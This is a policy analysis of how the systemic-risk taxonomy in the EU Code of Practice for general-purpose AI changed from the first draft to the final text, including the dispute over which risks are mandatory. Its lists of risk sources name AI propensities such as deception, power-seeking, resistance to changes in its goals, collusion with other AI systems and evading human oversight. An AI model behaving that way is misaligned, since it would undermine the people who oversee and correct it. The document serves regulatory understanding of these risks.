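# How the list of systemic risks changed across the drafts of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

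## The legal duty behind the list and the people who wrote it

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It came into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules concern AI systems, the finished products that people use. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which many of those products are built on. Companies with the most advanced models have extra duties to assess and mitigate the "systemic risks" those models may pose. The Act defines systemic risk and gives some examples, but it doesn't provide a complete list.

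The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document, fills that gap. Independent experts published three drafts and a final version between November 2024 and July 2025. Every version contains a taxonomy of systemic risks, including a core set that each signatory (a company that has signed the Code) must assess. That set shrank from six entries in the first draft to four in the final text. Much of the argument over what belonged in it depended on the wording of a few articles and recitals of the Act.

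### Which models carry the duty

The European Commission's online edition of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model in *Article 3* as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems or applications. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The definition applies however a company releases the model, whether as a free download or through a paid interface, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The provider is the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark.

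Only some of these models fall under the rules on systemic risk. Article 51, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, sets out two ways a model can qualify. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which evaluators are to establish with appropriate technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of experts that advises it. An annex to the Act lists the criteria for that decision.

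The quickest test in practice is how much computation went into training the model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training compute is a stand-in for what a model can do, and under a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of generality, capabilities and the associated systemic risk. It can be an imperfect stand-in. A provider above the threshold may contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024)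 warns that some models below the threshold may still pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding, meaning the software around a model that extends what it can do. The Act also obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, but the figure was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition specifies no particular skill or fixed level of danger. The standard is relative, so it rises each time somebody releases a better model. A model at the frontier in 2024 could fall well short of it two years later while remaining above the compute threshold.

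### What makes a risk systemic

Article 3(65) then builds the definition of systemic risk on top of that term. It has several elements, and a risk has to satisfy all of them:

- It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
- It must have a significant impact on the Union market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
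- It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, that is, from the model's provider to the companies that build products on the model and on to the people who use them.

The definition's reference to the market reflects one of the Act's stated aims, which is to improve the functioning of the EU's internal market. Under the definition, a risk can count as affecting that market because of harm to people and institutions. Article 3(2) separately defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so a provider cannot dismiss a harm as no risk merely because it is improbable.

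The middle element is broad. It gives fundamental rights and public security equal weight, so it provides no reason to prioritise, say, weapons over discrimination. If the definition is to exclude anything that does serious damage on a large scale, it has to do so mostly through the opening words about high-impact capabilities. How much those words exclude was disputed during the drafting.

Recital 110 contains the Act's own examples of systemic risks, in an expressly open-ended list. Recitals are the paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. They explain its purpose and help courts to interpret it, but they impose no duties by themselves. The text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page includes major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, and effects on democracy. A fuller text of *Recital 110* adds public and economic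 security and the dissemination of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content".

According to the recital, such risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach and can arise at any point in its lifecycle. Influences on them include misuse, the model's reliability, fairness, security, autonomy and access to tools, how its provider releases it, and how easily someone can remove its safeguards. The recital then lists concerns that "international approaches" had already identified, including intentional misuse, unintended problems of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission's 2024 questions and answers condense the recital into a few examples: lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons development, loss of control over autonomous models, and harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale.

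The recital lists catastrophes alongside harms to rights and public debate, without ranking them. Drafters could cite it to support either a short list of extreme dangers or one that included discrimination and disinformation.

### What the Act requires of providers and of the Code

The legal duty is in Article 55(1). As reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, it requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave); to assess and mitigate systemic risks; to track and report serious incidents; and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Only the second task, in point (b), needs a taxonomy. It covers "possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the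 market or its use.

A provider reading only point (b) would know that it must look for systemic risks and their sources, but not which ones a regulator expects it to document. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to supply this detail. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, summarises the article as requiring the AI Office and the AI Board to ensure that the Code covers at least the obligations on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and the Board consists of one representative per Member State. The European Commission's *Recital 116* page gives a more specific instruction, that codes of practice "should help to establish a risk taxonomy" setting out the type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level,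 including their sources. The codes should also focus on specific measures for assessing and mitigating risks.

A provider that signs the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, although adherence is not conclusive evidence that the provider has met its obligations. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories also benefit from "streamlined compliance". A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show by other adequate means that it fulfils them, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code's measures, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

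The legal duty also covers systemic risks that the Code does not list. In the preamble to the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), signatories recognise that the absence of a specific measure does not absolve them of responsibility for systemic risks as they emerge, and the third draft has a similar clause. The Act therefore still covered a risk after it was taken off the mandatory list, but signatories no longer all had to assess it by name. A provider had to assess it only if it concluded that its model posed that risk.

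### Who drafted the Code

The AI Office organised the work but did not write the Code itself. It appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, whom the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) describes as independent experts. Their opening statement in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the selection criteria as expertise, experience, independence (including the absence of financial interests), and a balance of gender and geography.

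The chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert co-chaired Working Group 1, on transparency and copyright, whose rules apply to general-purpose models generally. The other three groups dealt only with models that pose systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired Working Group 2, on identifying and assessing systemic risk, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs. Yoshua Bengio chaired Working Group 3, on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake chaired Working Group 4, on governance. The work of these three groups became the Safety and Security chapter of the final Code.

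Working Group 2's part mattered to the other two because the Code's commitments apply in order. In the third draft, for example, a signatory first identifies its model's systemic risks, then analyses them, and then decides whether they are acceptable. A risk left out at the first step is not considered in the later ones.

The chairs also published their drafting principles. Measures had to align with the Act and with international approaches, including standards from AI safety institutes. They also had to be proportionate, meaning suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome. The chairs wanted the text to be "future-proof", fit for models that did not yet exist. The third draft adds an assumption that only a small number of models and providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules. Proportionality favours a short mandatory list, but the aim of covering unknown future models is some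 reason to include more risks.

A much larger group took part alongside the chairs, made up of participants from industry, academia and civil society, representatives of Member States and international observers. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) puts it at around 1,000 stakeholders, while Marcelin and Apraxine cite a Commission figure of nearly 1,400 for the first round. Participants could comment in writing and attend working group meetings. Model providers also had dedicated workshops with the chairs, one of which fed into the first draft. In March 2025 the chairs said they planned additional workshops for civil society organisations and for downstream industry.

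### Four texts in eight months

The chairs say they began work in October 2024, after a public consultation that closed in September. The submission counts come from their statement in the third draft.

| Stage | Date | Written feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | closed September 2024 | 427 submissions |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 354 submissions |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 336 submissions |
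| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | due by 30 March 2025 |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | |

The statement does not break down its totals by type of respondent or by subject, so they do not show how many people wanted a given risk on or off the list.

The early rounds were fast. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the second draft appeared three weeks after that deadline. The chairs acknowledged that the first draft was "light in detail", said there had been too little time to work out detailed proposals, and attached open questions for participants to answer. The last round took far longer. The Act required a finished Code by 2 May 2025, but Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) dates the final text to 10 July, about ten weeks late.

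In the meantime, according to Marcelin and Apraxine, the Commission had begun to emphasise competitiveness and simpler rules, and several European industries had called for a pause in the Act's implementation. The drafters had to turn legal rules into technical ones while the Commission, which had commissioned the work, was trying to simplify. The briefing does not link this pressure to any particular change in the list of risks.

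The AI Office and the Board published their assessment of the Code's adequacy on 1 August 2025, and the obligations began to apply the next day. Meta, the provider of the Llama models, refused to sign. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), changed the procedure for judging codes. Under the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The new paragraph drops the Commission's earlier power to approve a code by implementing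 act and so give it general validity across the EU.

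## How the list is organised in each of the four texts

Measure 6 of the European Commission's first draft divides the taxonomy into the three parts that Recital 116 names: types, nature and sources. The final Code keeps versions of all three, but the chairs rearranged and renamed them. In the third draft, the chairs also moved the whole taxonomy from the body of the Code into an appendix.

Some labels also changed meaning, which makes the texts easy to misread side by side. For example, "types" of risk refers to six specific dangers in the first draft but to five very broad categories in the final Code.

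### From one list to two

The first draft names six systemic risks in a single list: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated use of models for AI research and development; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Signatories "will treat" all six as systemic risks and use them when identifying which risks a particular model poses.

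Under a paragraph after the list, signatories "may identify further systemic risks", considering for example major accidents, large-scale privacy infringements, or large-scale harm to public health or democratic processes. Although this paragraph has no heading, the first draft already had two levels in substance: a list that signatories had to use and a looser set of suggestions.

The part on the nature of risks gave signatories eight dimensions for describing a risk, such as who drives it (a state, a group, an individual, an autonomous AI agent or nobody identifiable), whether it is intentional, and whether it arrives suddenly or gradually. It did not sort risks into either level. In an accompanying box, the chairs invited views on which risks they should prioritise "for addition to the main taxonomy".

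Five weeks later, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) gave the looser set its own heading. Commitment 3 sets out the considerations the chairs had used to choose risks, followed by five "selected systemic risks", a separate list of "additional risks for consideration", and the sources. The chairs reduced the first draft's six risks to five by merging automated AI research into the entry on loss of control, which they renamed "loss of human oversight". They do not mention the merger in their note on the changes to Commitment 3. They write that they aimed to mark clearly which risks "form the immediate basis for risk identification" while leaving signatories "significant flexibility" to find others.

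It is hard to tell from the draft how much weight the second list carried. Signatories "commit to considering" the additional risks under section 3.3, but are only "invited to draw from" the same list under Commitment 7, which sets out the identification process. Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, a commentary from February 2025, questioned what difference there would be in practice between committing to "treat" a risk as systemic and committing to "consider" it. It also argued that the distinction fit poorly with the place of fundamental rights in the Act. The first complaint is stronger because the draft gives the second list different force in section 3.3 and Commitment 7.

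The lists stayed in the Code, although the AI Office had raised the possibility of moving them to its own guidelines. In a box at the head of Commitment 3, it wrote that the lists and some of the considerations "might ultimately be better placed" there, because "systemic risk" is a legal term that has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that never sign the Code.

The European Commission's third draft puts the procedure signatories follow to select risks in Measure II.3.1, and the lists it refers to in Appendix 1, headed "Systemic Risk Taxonomy". Appendix 1.1 has four "selected types of systemic risk": cyber offence, CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Discrimination is no longer among them. The draft returns to the earlier name "loss of control" after stakeholders found it clearer.

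The consideration list became Appendix 1.2, under the new label "other types of risks for potential consideration". The chairs regrouped its contents under three headings that follow the definition in Article 3(65): public health, safety and public security; fundamental rights; and society as a whole.

In the third draft, whether a risk was on the mandatory list also made more difference to how signatories had to assess it. The second draft required them to define risk tiers, levels of severity that trigger decisions about mitigation, for every systemic risk they identified. In the third draft, the chairs made tiers mandatory only for the four risks in Appendix 1.1 and optional for any others, citing feedback that tiers may not suit every risk. Signatories also had to use best efforts to express their estimates as quantitative indicators, at least for those four risks. A company that identified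 a further risk from Appendix 1.2 could therefore assess it less formally.

The word "selected" was ambiguous here, because it described both the four risks in Appendix 1.1 and any risk that a signatory selected under Measure II.3.1. The final Code calls the four "specified" risks, which removes the ambiguity, though this may not have been the reason for the change.

### The final Code reverses the order

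*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) puts the general categories first and the named risks last. Appendix 1.1 lists five broad types: risks to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A paragraph of examples follows, which includes most of the old consideration list. Appendix 1.2 covers the nature of systemic risks and Appendix 1.3 their sources. Appendix 1.4 lists the four specified risks, introduced as "based on" the types in 1.1 and chosen in light of the material in between.

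Formally, the four risks are the result of applying the taxonomy, whereas earlier drafts started with them. The legal effect is still close to that of the third draft. Under Measure 2.1, a signatory identifies systemic risks through its own process, starting from the five types of risk and the examples. It must also include the four risks in Appendix 1.4, regardless of the results of that process.

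The final text has no notes on what changed since the previous draft, so the chairs' commentary on the taxonomy ends in March 2025. Their closing statement, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, refers to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but does not discuss individual entries in the list.

The final text keeps the two-level structure. Appendix 1 still separates four risks that every signatory must assess from a larger group that a signatory has to assess only if its own process identifies them as systemic. It also still contains types, nature and sources. Its heading changed from "Systemic Risk Taxonomy" to "Systemic risks and other considerations", and the label "other types of risks for potential consideration" disappeared. Torchio and Goodger (2025) read the final text differently in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the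 EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre think tank. They count the removal of the "contentious risk taxonomy" among the most notable changes and welcome a Code that "does not distinguish between systemic risks".

### Where each risk stood

The table shows how each of the four texts treats each risk. "Mandatory" means the risk has its own entry on the list every signatory must use. "For consideration" means it appears among the further risks or examples, whatever the text calls them. "Merged" means another entry covers it, and "absent" means it is on neither list.

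| Risk | First draft (Nov 2024) | Second draft (Dec 2024) | Third draft (Mar 2025) | Final Code (Jul 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| CBRN | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
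| Automated AI research and development | Mandatory | Merged into loss of human oversight | Merged into loss of control | Merged into loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | For consideration | For consideration |
| False content, including disinformation | Merged into persuasion and manipulation | Absent | For consideration | For consideration |
| Illegal content in general | Absent | For consideration | For consideration | For consideration |
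| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Absent (open question) | For consideration | For consideration | For consideration |
| Privacy | For consideration | For consideration | For consideration | For consideration |
| Surveillance | For consideration | For consideration | Absent | Absent |
| Freedom of expression | Absent | Absent | For consideration | For consideration |
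| Democratic processes | For consideration | For consideration | For consideration | For consideration |
| Public health, safety and public security | For consideration | For consideration | For consideration | For consideration |
| Public mental health | Absent | Absent | Absent | For consideration |
| Major accidents | For consideration | For consideration | For consideration | For consideration |
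| Critical infrastructure | For consideration | For consideration | For consideration | For consideration |
| Model malfunction; reliance on a few models | Absent | For consideration | Absent | Absent |
| Economic or financial stability | For consideration | For consideration | For consideration | For consideration |
| Environment | For consideration | For consideration | For consideration | For consideration |
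| Non-human welfare | Absent | For consideration | For consideration | For consideration |
| Human agency | For consideration | For consideration | Absent | Absent |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Absent | For consideration |

The list fell from six entries to four through two changes. Automated AI research lost its separate entry but stayed within another mandatory one, so signatories still had to look at it. Discrimination moved to the consideration list, making it the only one of the original six risks that was no longer mandatory.

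False content is a partial exception. The first draft put large-scale disinformation and misinformation inside the mandatory entry on persuasion and manipulation. The second draft's entry on manipulation still covers "harmful distortions of public discourse" but omits the word "disinformation". The third draft puts false content on the consideration list.

In November 2024 the chairs asked what they should add to the main list, but eight months later they had added nothing to it and had moved no risks there from the consideration list. The consideration list did gain entries, and the final Code was the first text to name public mental health and concentration of power.

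An "absent" in the lower half of the table means little, because the further risks are mostly examples and every version allows signatories to identify others. Surveillance, for example, can still fall under privacy or fundamental rights in a version that doesn't name it.

### When discrimination left the mandatory list

In Measure 3.2 of the second draft, "large-scale, illegal discrimination" is the fourth of the five risks that signatories "commit to treating" as systemic, with the same standing as CBRN risks. Filodiritto listed it correctly in February 2025, when the second draft was still the current text. Accounts of the drafting sometimes mistakenly date the downgrading of discrimination to this draft, as Torchio and Goodger do when they report criticism that it "labelled serious concerns, such as large-scale discrimination, as optional".

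The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, dropped discrimination from the mandatory list. Discrimination is the only one of the five selected risks without a successor in Appendix 1.1. The chairs' note on that appendix does not mention it by name. They wrote that they had "sharpened" the list, and that some risks "previously considered for inclusion" were serious but better addressed through other parts of the Act or other laws. That phrasing understates the change, because discrimination had been on the mandatory list in both earlier drafts.

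Discrimination was still on the mandatory list in the second draft. The chairs removed it in the third draft, after a round of feedback on the second, and gave their reasons in the third draft's notes. The second draft's notes explain a different change. A reader skimming the second draft could easily assume that it had already moved discrimination to the separate consideration list, because it introduced that list, which had items on fundamental rights and on harm from "model malfunction or bias".

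The appendix to the final Code mentions discrimination twice. Appendix 1.1 includes "non-discrimination" among its examples, and Appendix 1.3 includes "discriminatory bias" among its sources. Torchio and Goodger overlook this when they recommend that future revisions add discrimination to the appendix. It is not, however, one of the final Code's four specified risks.

### The lists of sources

Every version also lists sources of risk, which are factors that can give rise to a systemic risk, alone or in combination. The chairs sorted them into three groups. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as planning over long periods. Propensities are how it tends to behave. The third group covers the model's configuration and surroundings, including its access to tools, its number of users and how easily someone can remove its safeguards.

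The first draft has seven propensities: misalignment with human intent or values, a tendency to deceive, bias, confabulation (making things up), lack of reliability and security, "goal-pursuing" together with resistance to changes in its goals and "power-seeking", and "colluding" with other AI systems. In the second draft the chairs added two more:

- "Lawlessness" means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have, or to the legally protected interests of the people affected. An AI model is not itself a legal person with duties to break, which is presumably why the definition relies on the comparison with a human.
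- "Mis-coordination or conflict" with other AI models or systems is roughly the opposite of collusion. The danger in collusion is that systems work together when they should not, and here it is that they fail to work together or work against one another.

The chairs did not explain either addition. They did say that they changed the list of capabilities to make clear that capabilities "are not risks in themselves". In the headings, "dangerous model capabilities" accordingly became "model capabilities". The chairs also added automated AI research, which no longer had its own entry among the risks, to the list of capabilities.

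The third draft expanded the capabilities from seven items to thirteen, partly because the chairs split some combined items in two. The new items include the capability to evade human oversight, use tools and control physical systems. The draft kept the nine propensities, with some rewording.

The final Code keeps almost all of this, including lawlessness, mis-coordination and collusion. It lists fourteen capabilities, ten propensities and thirteen other sources. The additional capability is one that "could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". The tenth propensity comes from splitting misalignment into two items, one for human intent and one for human values, and the item on values gives disregard for fundamental rights as its example. The item on "hallucination" now also covers producing misinformation and obscuring where information came from.

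Signatories' duties towards these lists also changed. In the second draft, signatories "commit to considering" the sources in one place and "may consider" them in another, the same inconsistency as in its treatment of the additional risks. The third draft is stricter. For each selected risk, signatories must write at least one scenario of how it could come about and identify the sources involved, drawing on at least the listed ones. In the final Code, signatories use the list, which is expressly non-exhaustive, when they analyse candidate risks and decide which are systemic.

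All four texts list bias among the propensities, calling it "discriminatory bias" from the second draft onwards. When discrimination was dropped from the mandatory list, bias stayed in the taxonomy as a possible cause of systemic risk. A signatory can therefore examine a model's bias as a possible cause of other systemic risks without having to assess large-scale discrimination as one.

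## The test for deciding which risks are systemic

The first draft named six systemic risks but gave no rule for choosing them. The chairs asked participants to suggest criteria, published ten considerations of their own in December 2024, then cut and rearranged them in the next two texts. The consideration that came to matter most was whether a risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. This wording comes from Article 3(65) of the AI Act, and its meaning was disputed throughout.

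### The first draft described risks without testing them

The first draft used eight dimensions to describe a risk: its origin, the actors driving it, their intent, its novelty, the ratio of its probability to its severity, how fast it materialises, how visible it is as it materialises, and the course of events it follows. The law firm Freshfields says these characteristics influence how a provider assesses and mitigates a risk. They don't help to decide whether a risk is systemic, because the draft attached no consequence to whether a risk was, for example, new or sudden.

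It also wasn't clear where the six entries came from. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2024), a commentary from a Washington think tank, found the elements of the taxonomy "already hinted at" in Recital 110. Freshfields thought the types of risk went beyond those in the Act and seemed to draw on international sources such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers.

The chairs left the criteria as an open question, which A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice* listed alongside the question of which risks to prioritise. In its feedback form for the draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office asked participants which considerations or criteria were relevant to deciding whether a risk is systemic, and which risks they would add to the main list on that basis. Each answer was limited to 500 characters,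 which left little room for a legal argument about a definition as dense as Article 3(65).

### Ten considerations in the second draft

Three weeks after the deadline for those answers, the chairs published ten considerations. In their note on the changes, they called this their main change to the taxonomy. They said they had used the considerations to create the taxonomy and suggested them to signatories as "a first basis for risk identification". The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* divides them into three groups.

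Three considerations come from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the AI Act: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, its impact is significant, and that impact results from the models' reach or from negative effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. The chairs left out the last part of that definition, that the risk can spread at scale across the value chain.

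Four concern the nature of the risk:

- High velocity: harm can arrive faster than defences and decision-makers can respond.
- Compounding or cascading: one harm can set off others across several layers of society or technology.
- Irreversibility: people cannot undo the harm, or can do so only with great difficulty.
- Asymmetric impact: a few people or events can cause very large effects.

The last three parts of the test are practical. "Coverage" means that the risk is sufficiently recognised in major international documents. The draft gives four examples: the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct, the interim international scientific report on AI safety, and reports from the OECD and the UN's advisory body on AI. Model providers should also be able to assess the risk, using methods that exist or could reasonably be developed. "Established practice" means that someone has already shown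 that at least some aspects of the risk can be assessed.

The chairs allowed for cases in which a provider can assess a risk but can't do much to reduce it. For example, a provider may be able to measure how persuasive its model is but have little control over how a political campaign uses it.

The draft does not say how to combine the ten criteria, or whether a risk must meet all of them. It also doesn't say how a provider should treat a severe, irreversible risk that nobody yet knows how to measure. The preamble to the same section cites the EU's precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to ignore a serious danger. This principle fits poorly with established practice, which favours risks that researchers already understand.

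The chairs said they used the considerations to identify the five selected risks, but all five had already appeared in some form in the first draft, before the considerations were public. This also limits what the considerations can explain about the selection. The five included large-scale discrimination, so in December 2024 the chairs evidently thought it was compatible with a set of considerations that listed specificity to high-impact capabilities first.

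### What the later texts kept

In the third draft, the chairs removed the section on considerations and moved some of its contents to a list of six considerations under "Nature of systemic risks". They dropped all three practical considerations, explaining that these "may be subject to change" and may depend on a signatory's circumstances. The six considerations were for selecting risks beyond the four on the mandatory list.

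*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides the final list into three "essential" and six "contributing" characteristics. The essential ones follow the wording of Article 3(65) more closely than either earlier version did, and they include spread across the value chain for the first time.

| Consideration | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
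|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Listed | Listed, as "specific to advanced capabilities" | Essential |
| Significant impact | Listed | Listed, as large-scale negative effects | Essential, with "on the Union market" added |
| Can spread at scale across the value chain | Absent | Absent | Essential |
| Results from reach or from effects on health, safety, security, rights or society | Listed | Absent from the considerations | Reach becomes a contributing characteristic; the five areas become the types of risk |
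| Increases with capabilities or emerges at the frontier | Absent | Absent | Contributing |
| High velocity | Listed | Listed | Contributing |
| Compounding or cascading | Listed | Listed | Contributing |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Listed | Listed | Contributing |
| Asymmetric impact | Listed | Listed | Contributing |
| Coverage in international frameworks | Listed | Dropped | Not a criterion |
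| Assessable by model providers | Listed | Dropped | Not a criterion |
| Established practice | Listed | Dropped | Not a criterion |

The split solves part of the second draft's problem by making clear that speed alone doesn't make a risk systemic and that a slow-moving risk can still qualify. The Code still doesn't specify how many contributing characteristics a risk must have or how to weight them. These characteristics "inform" a signatory's judgement.

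They can also help a provider explain a choice it has already made. A safety framework on the website of METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the four specified risks by their potential for "cascading effects, asymmetric impact, and/or difficulty of containment". The Code's contributing characteristics include the first two but not difficulty of containment, although they do include irreversibility, which is similar.

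The final Code still refers to international coverage, describing the four specified risks as chosen while "taking into account international approaches". But this describes how the chairs chose those risks, and a signatory doesn't have to check any other risk against international documents.

The final text adds "capability-dependent" as a contributing characteristic, which bears on the dispute over capabilities. It means that a risk grows with a model's capabilities or may emerge at their frontier. The text separately lists "specific to high-impact capabilities" as an essential characteristic. Listing both would be redundant if they meant the same thing, so a risk can probably grow as models improve without being specific to the most capable ones. The Code does not define the difference.

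### The AI Office's doubts about using a code

The AI Office suggested that its own guidelines might be a better place for the lists and for some of the considerations. If these considerations amount to an interpretation of Article 3(65), there is a good case for the regulator to issue them, because a company that refuses to sign the Code hasn't accepted the Code's interpretation.

By March 2025 the chairs expected guidance on the scope of the rules, including when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on its own duties. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 address scope, such as which models the rules cover. They did not replace the Code's lists or its considerations, which stayed in Appendix 1. However, signatories agree to interpret the Code in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act, so the regulator has the final say on how the Code is interpreted.

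A document on artificialintelligenceact.eu urges the Commission to go further and state clearly in its enforcement priorities that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". The request is part of an argument that the compute threshold may soon cover hundreds of models. A narrow definition of risk would then limit the burden even if more models were regulated.

### The argument from high-impact capabilities

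The chairs wrote that they had focused the mandatory list in the third draft on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They did not set out the reasoning in steps. It can be reconstructed as follows:

1. Article 55(1) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and no other kind.
2. Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities.
3. Under Article 3(64), those are capabilities that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models.
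4. A risk is "specific to" such capabilities only if it arises from them, so that less capable models would not pose it, or not to nearly the same degree.
5. The mandatory list should contain only risks that are systemic under the Act.

Therefore only risks that arise from high-impact capabilities belong on the list.

The first three premises restate the Act. The last is reasonable for a document meant to help companies show compliance, though a voluntary code could ask for more. The meaning of "specific to" is much more open, because the Act doesn't define the phrase.

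The Code's entries better fit a loose reading of the test, on which a risk passes if advanced capabilities make it substantially worse. In the final text, the entries on CBRN and cyber offence both refer to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the impact they could have. A strict reading, on which only the most advanced models could pose the risk, would exclude too much. Even cyber offence and chemical weapons might fail the test, because people can already write phishing emails with modest models and learn chemistry from search engines and textbooks.

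The looser reading makes the argument more plausible but weakens its conclusion. If a large increase in an existing danger is enough for a risk to count as systemic, a provider has to look at the evidence for each risk before ruling it out. Harm to fundamental rights can also grow with a model's capabilities, and the argument alone gives no reason to assume that it doesn't.

Because the standard in Article 3(64) changes over time, a risk may cease to be specific to high-impact capabilities just as it becomes more widespread. This could happen if only the best models can help someone plan a certain kind of attack today, but dozens of cheaper ones can do so in two years. The Code avoids this problem for the four risks it names by requiring signatories to assess them regardless.

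### The objections of the Center for Democracy and Technology

A week after the third draft appeared, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the chairs had adopted a narrow interpretation requiring "a cause-and-effect relationship" between high-impact capabilities and systemic risks. Under that interpretation, risks to fundamental rights that do not come from a model's technical lead over others would not count as systemic, however many people they affected.

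CDT first objects that this creates two hurdles. A model must qualify as posing systemic risk, and someone must then show that each risk is specific to its high-impact capabilities. CDT thinks the first hurdle should matter most, since under Recital 111 the thresholds for classifying models should be strong predictors of systemic risk. This is the weakest part of its case, because the Act itself has both steps. Article 51 classifies models, and Article 3(65) defines the risks their providers must assess. Passing the threshold is evidence that a model may pose systemic risks, but doesn't show which ones.

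CDT's argument from Recital 110 is better. Under that recital, systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. The recital also lists harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy among the concerns drawn from international approaches. CDT would therefore judge a risk by the scale of its impact. A flaw in a model that thousands of products rely on can do far more damage than the same flaw in an equally capable model that few products use.

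The narrow interpretation excludes many of the Act's own examples, so it needs more support than the chairs' single sentence. A defender can fairly answer that Article 3(65) mentions reach only to explain how an impact becomes significant, and that a recital cannot remove a condition from an article. But courts use recitals to interpret unclear wording, such as "specific to".

CDT also cites two other provisions to show that the legislators had fundamental rights in mind. One includes breaches of EU law protecting those rights among the serious incidents that providers must report. The other lets the Commission set its own rules if it finds that technical standards don't deal with fundamental rights adequately. CDT finds it "perplexing" that a failure to consider rights would be a reason to reject a standard but not a code. These provisions support a broad approach in general, though neither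 defines systemic risk.

CDT disputes the result of the narrow test, even assuming the test itself is right. It cites research finding that larger language models can become more biased against speakers of African-American English while getting better at understanding the dialect. This evidence that a harm increases with scale covers only one dialect and one form of bias, but it is enough to show that a provider can't dismiss rights risks as unrelated to capabilities without testing them.

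### Consensus abroad and laws at home

CDT also argues that the third draft departs from international consensus. Article 56 requires codes of practice to take international approaches into account, and the International AI Safety Report, an expert review published in January 2025, treats privacy and environmental harm as systemic risks. CDT objects that the draft made privacy optional and left out the environment. CDT is wrong about the environment, because the draft's consideration list includes "risk to the environment".

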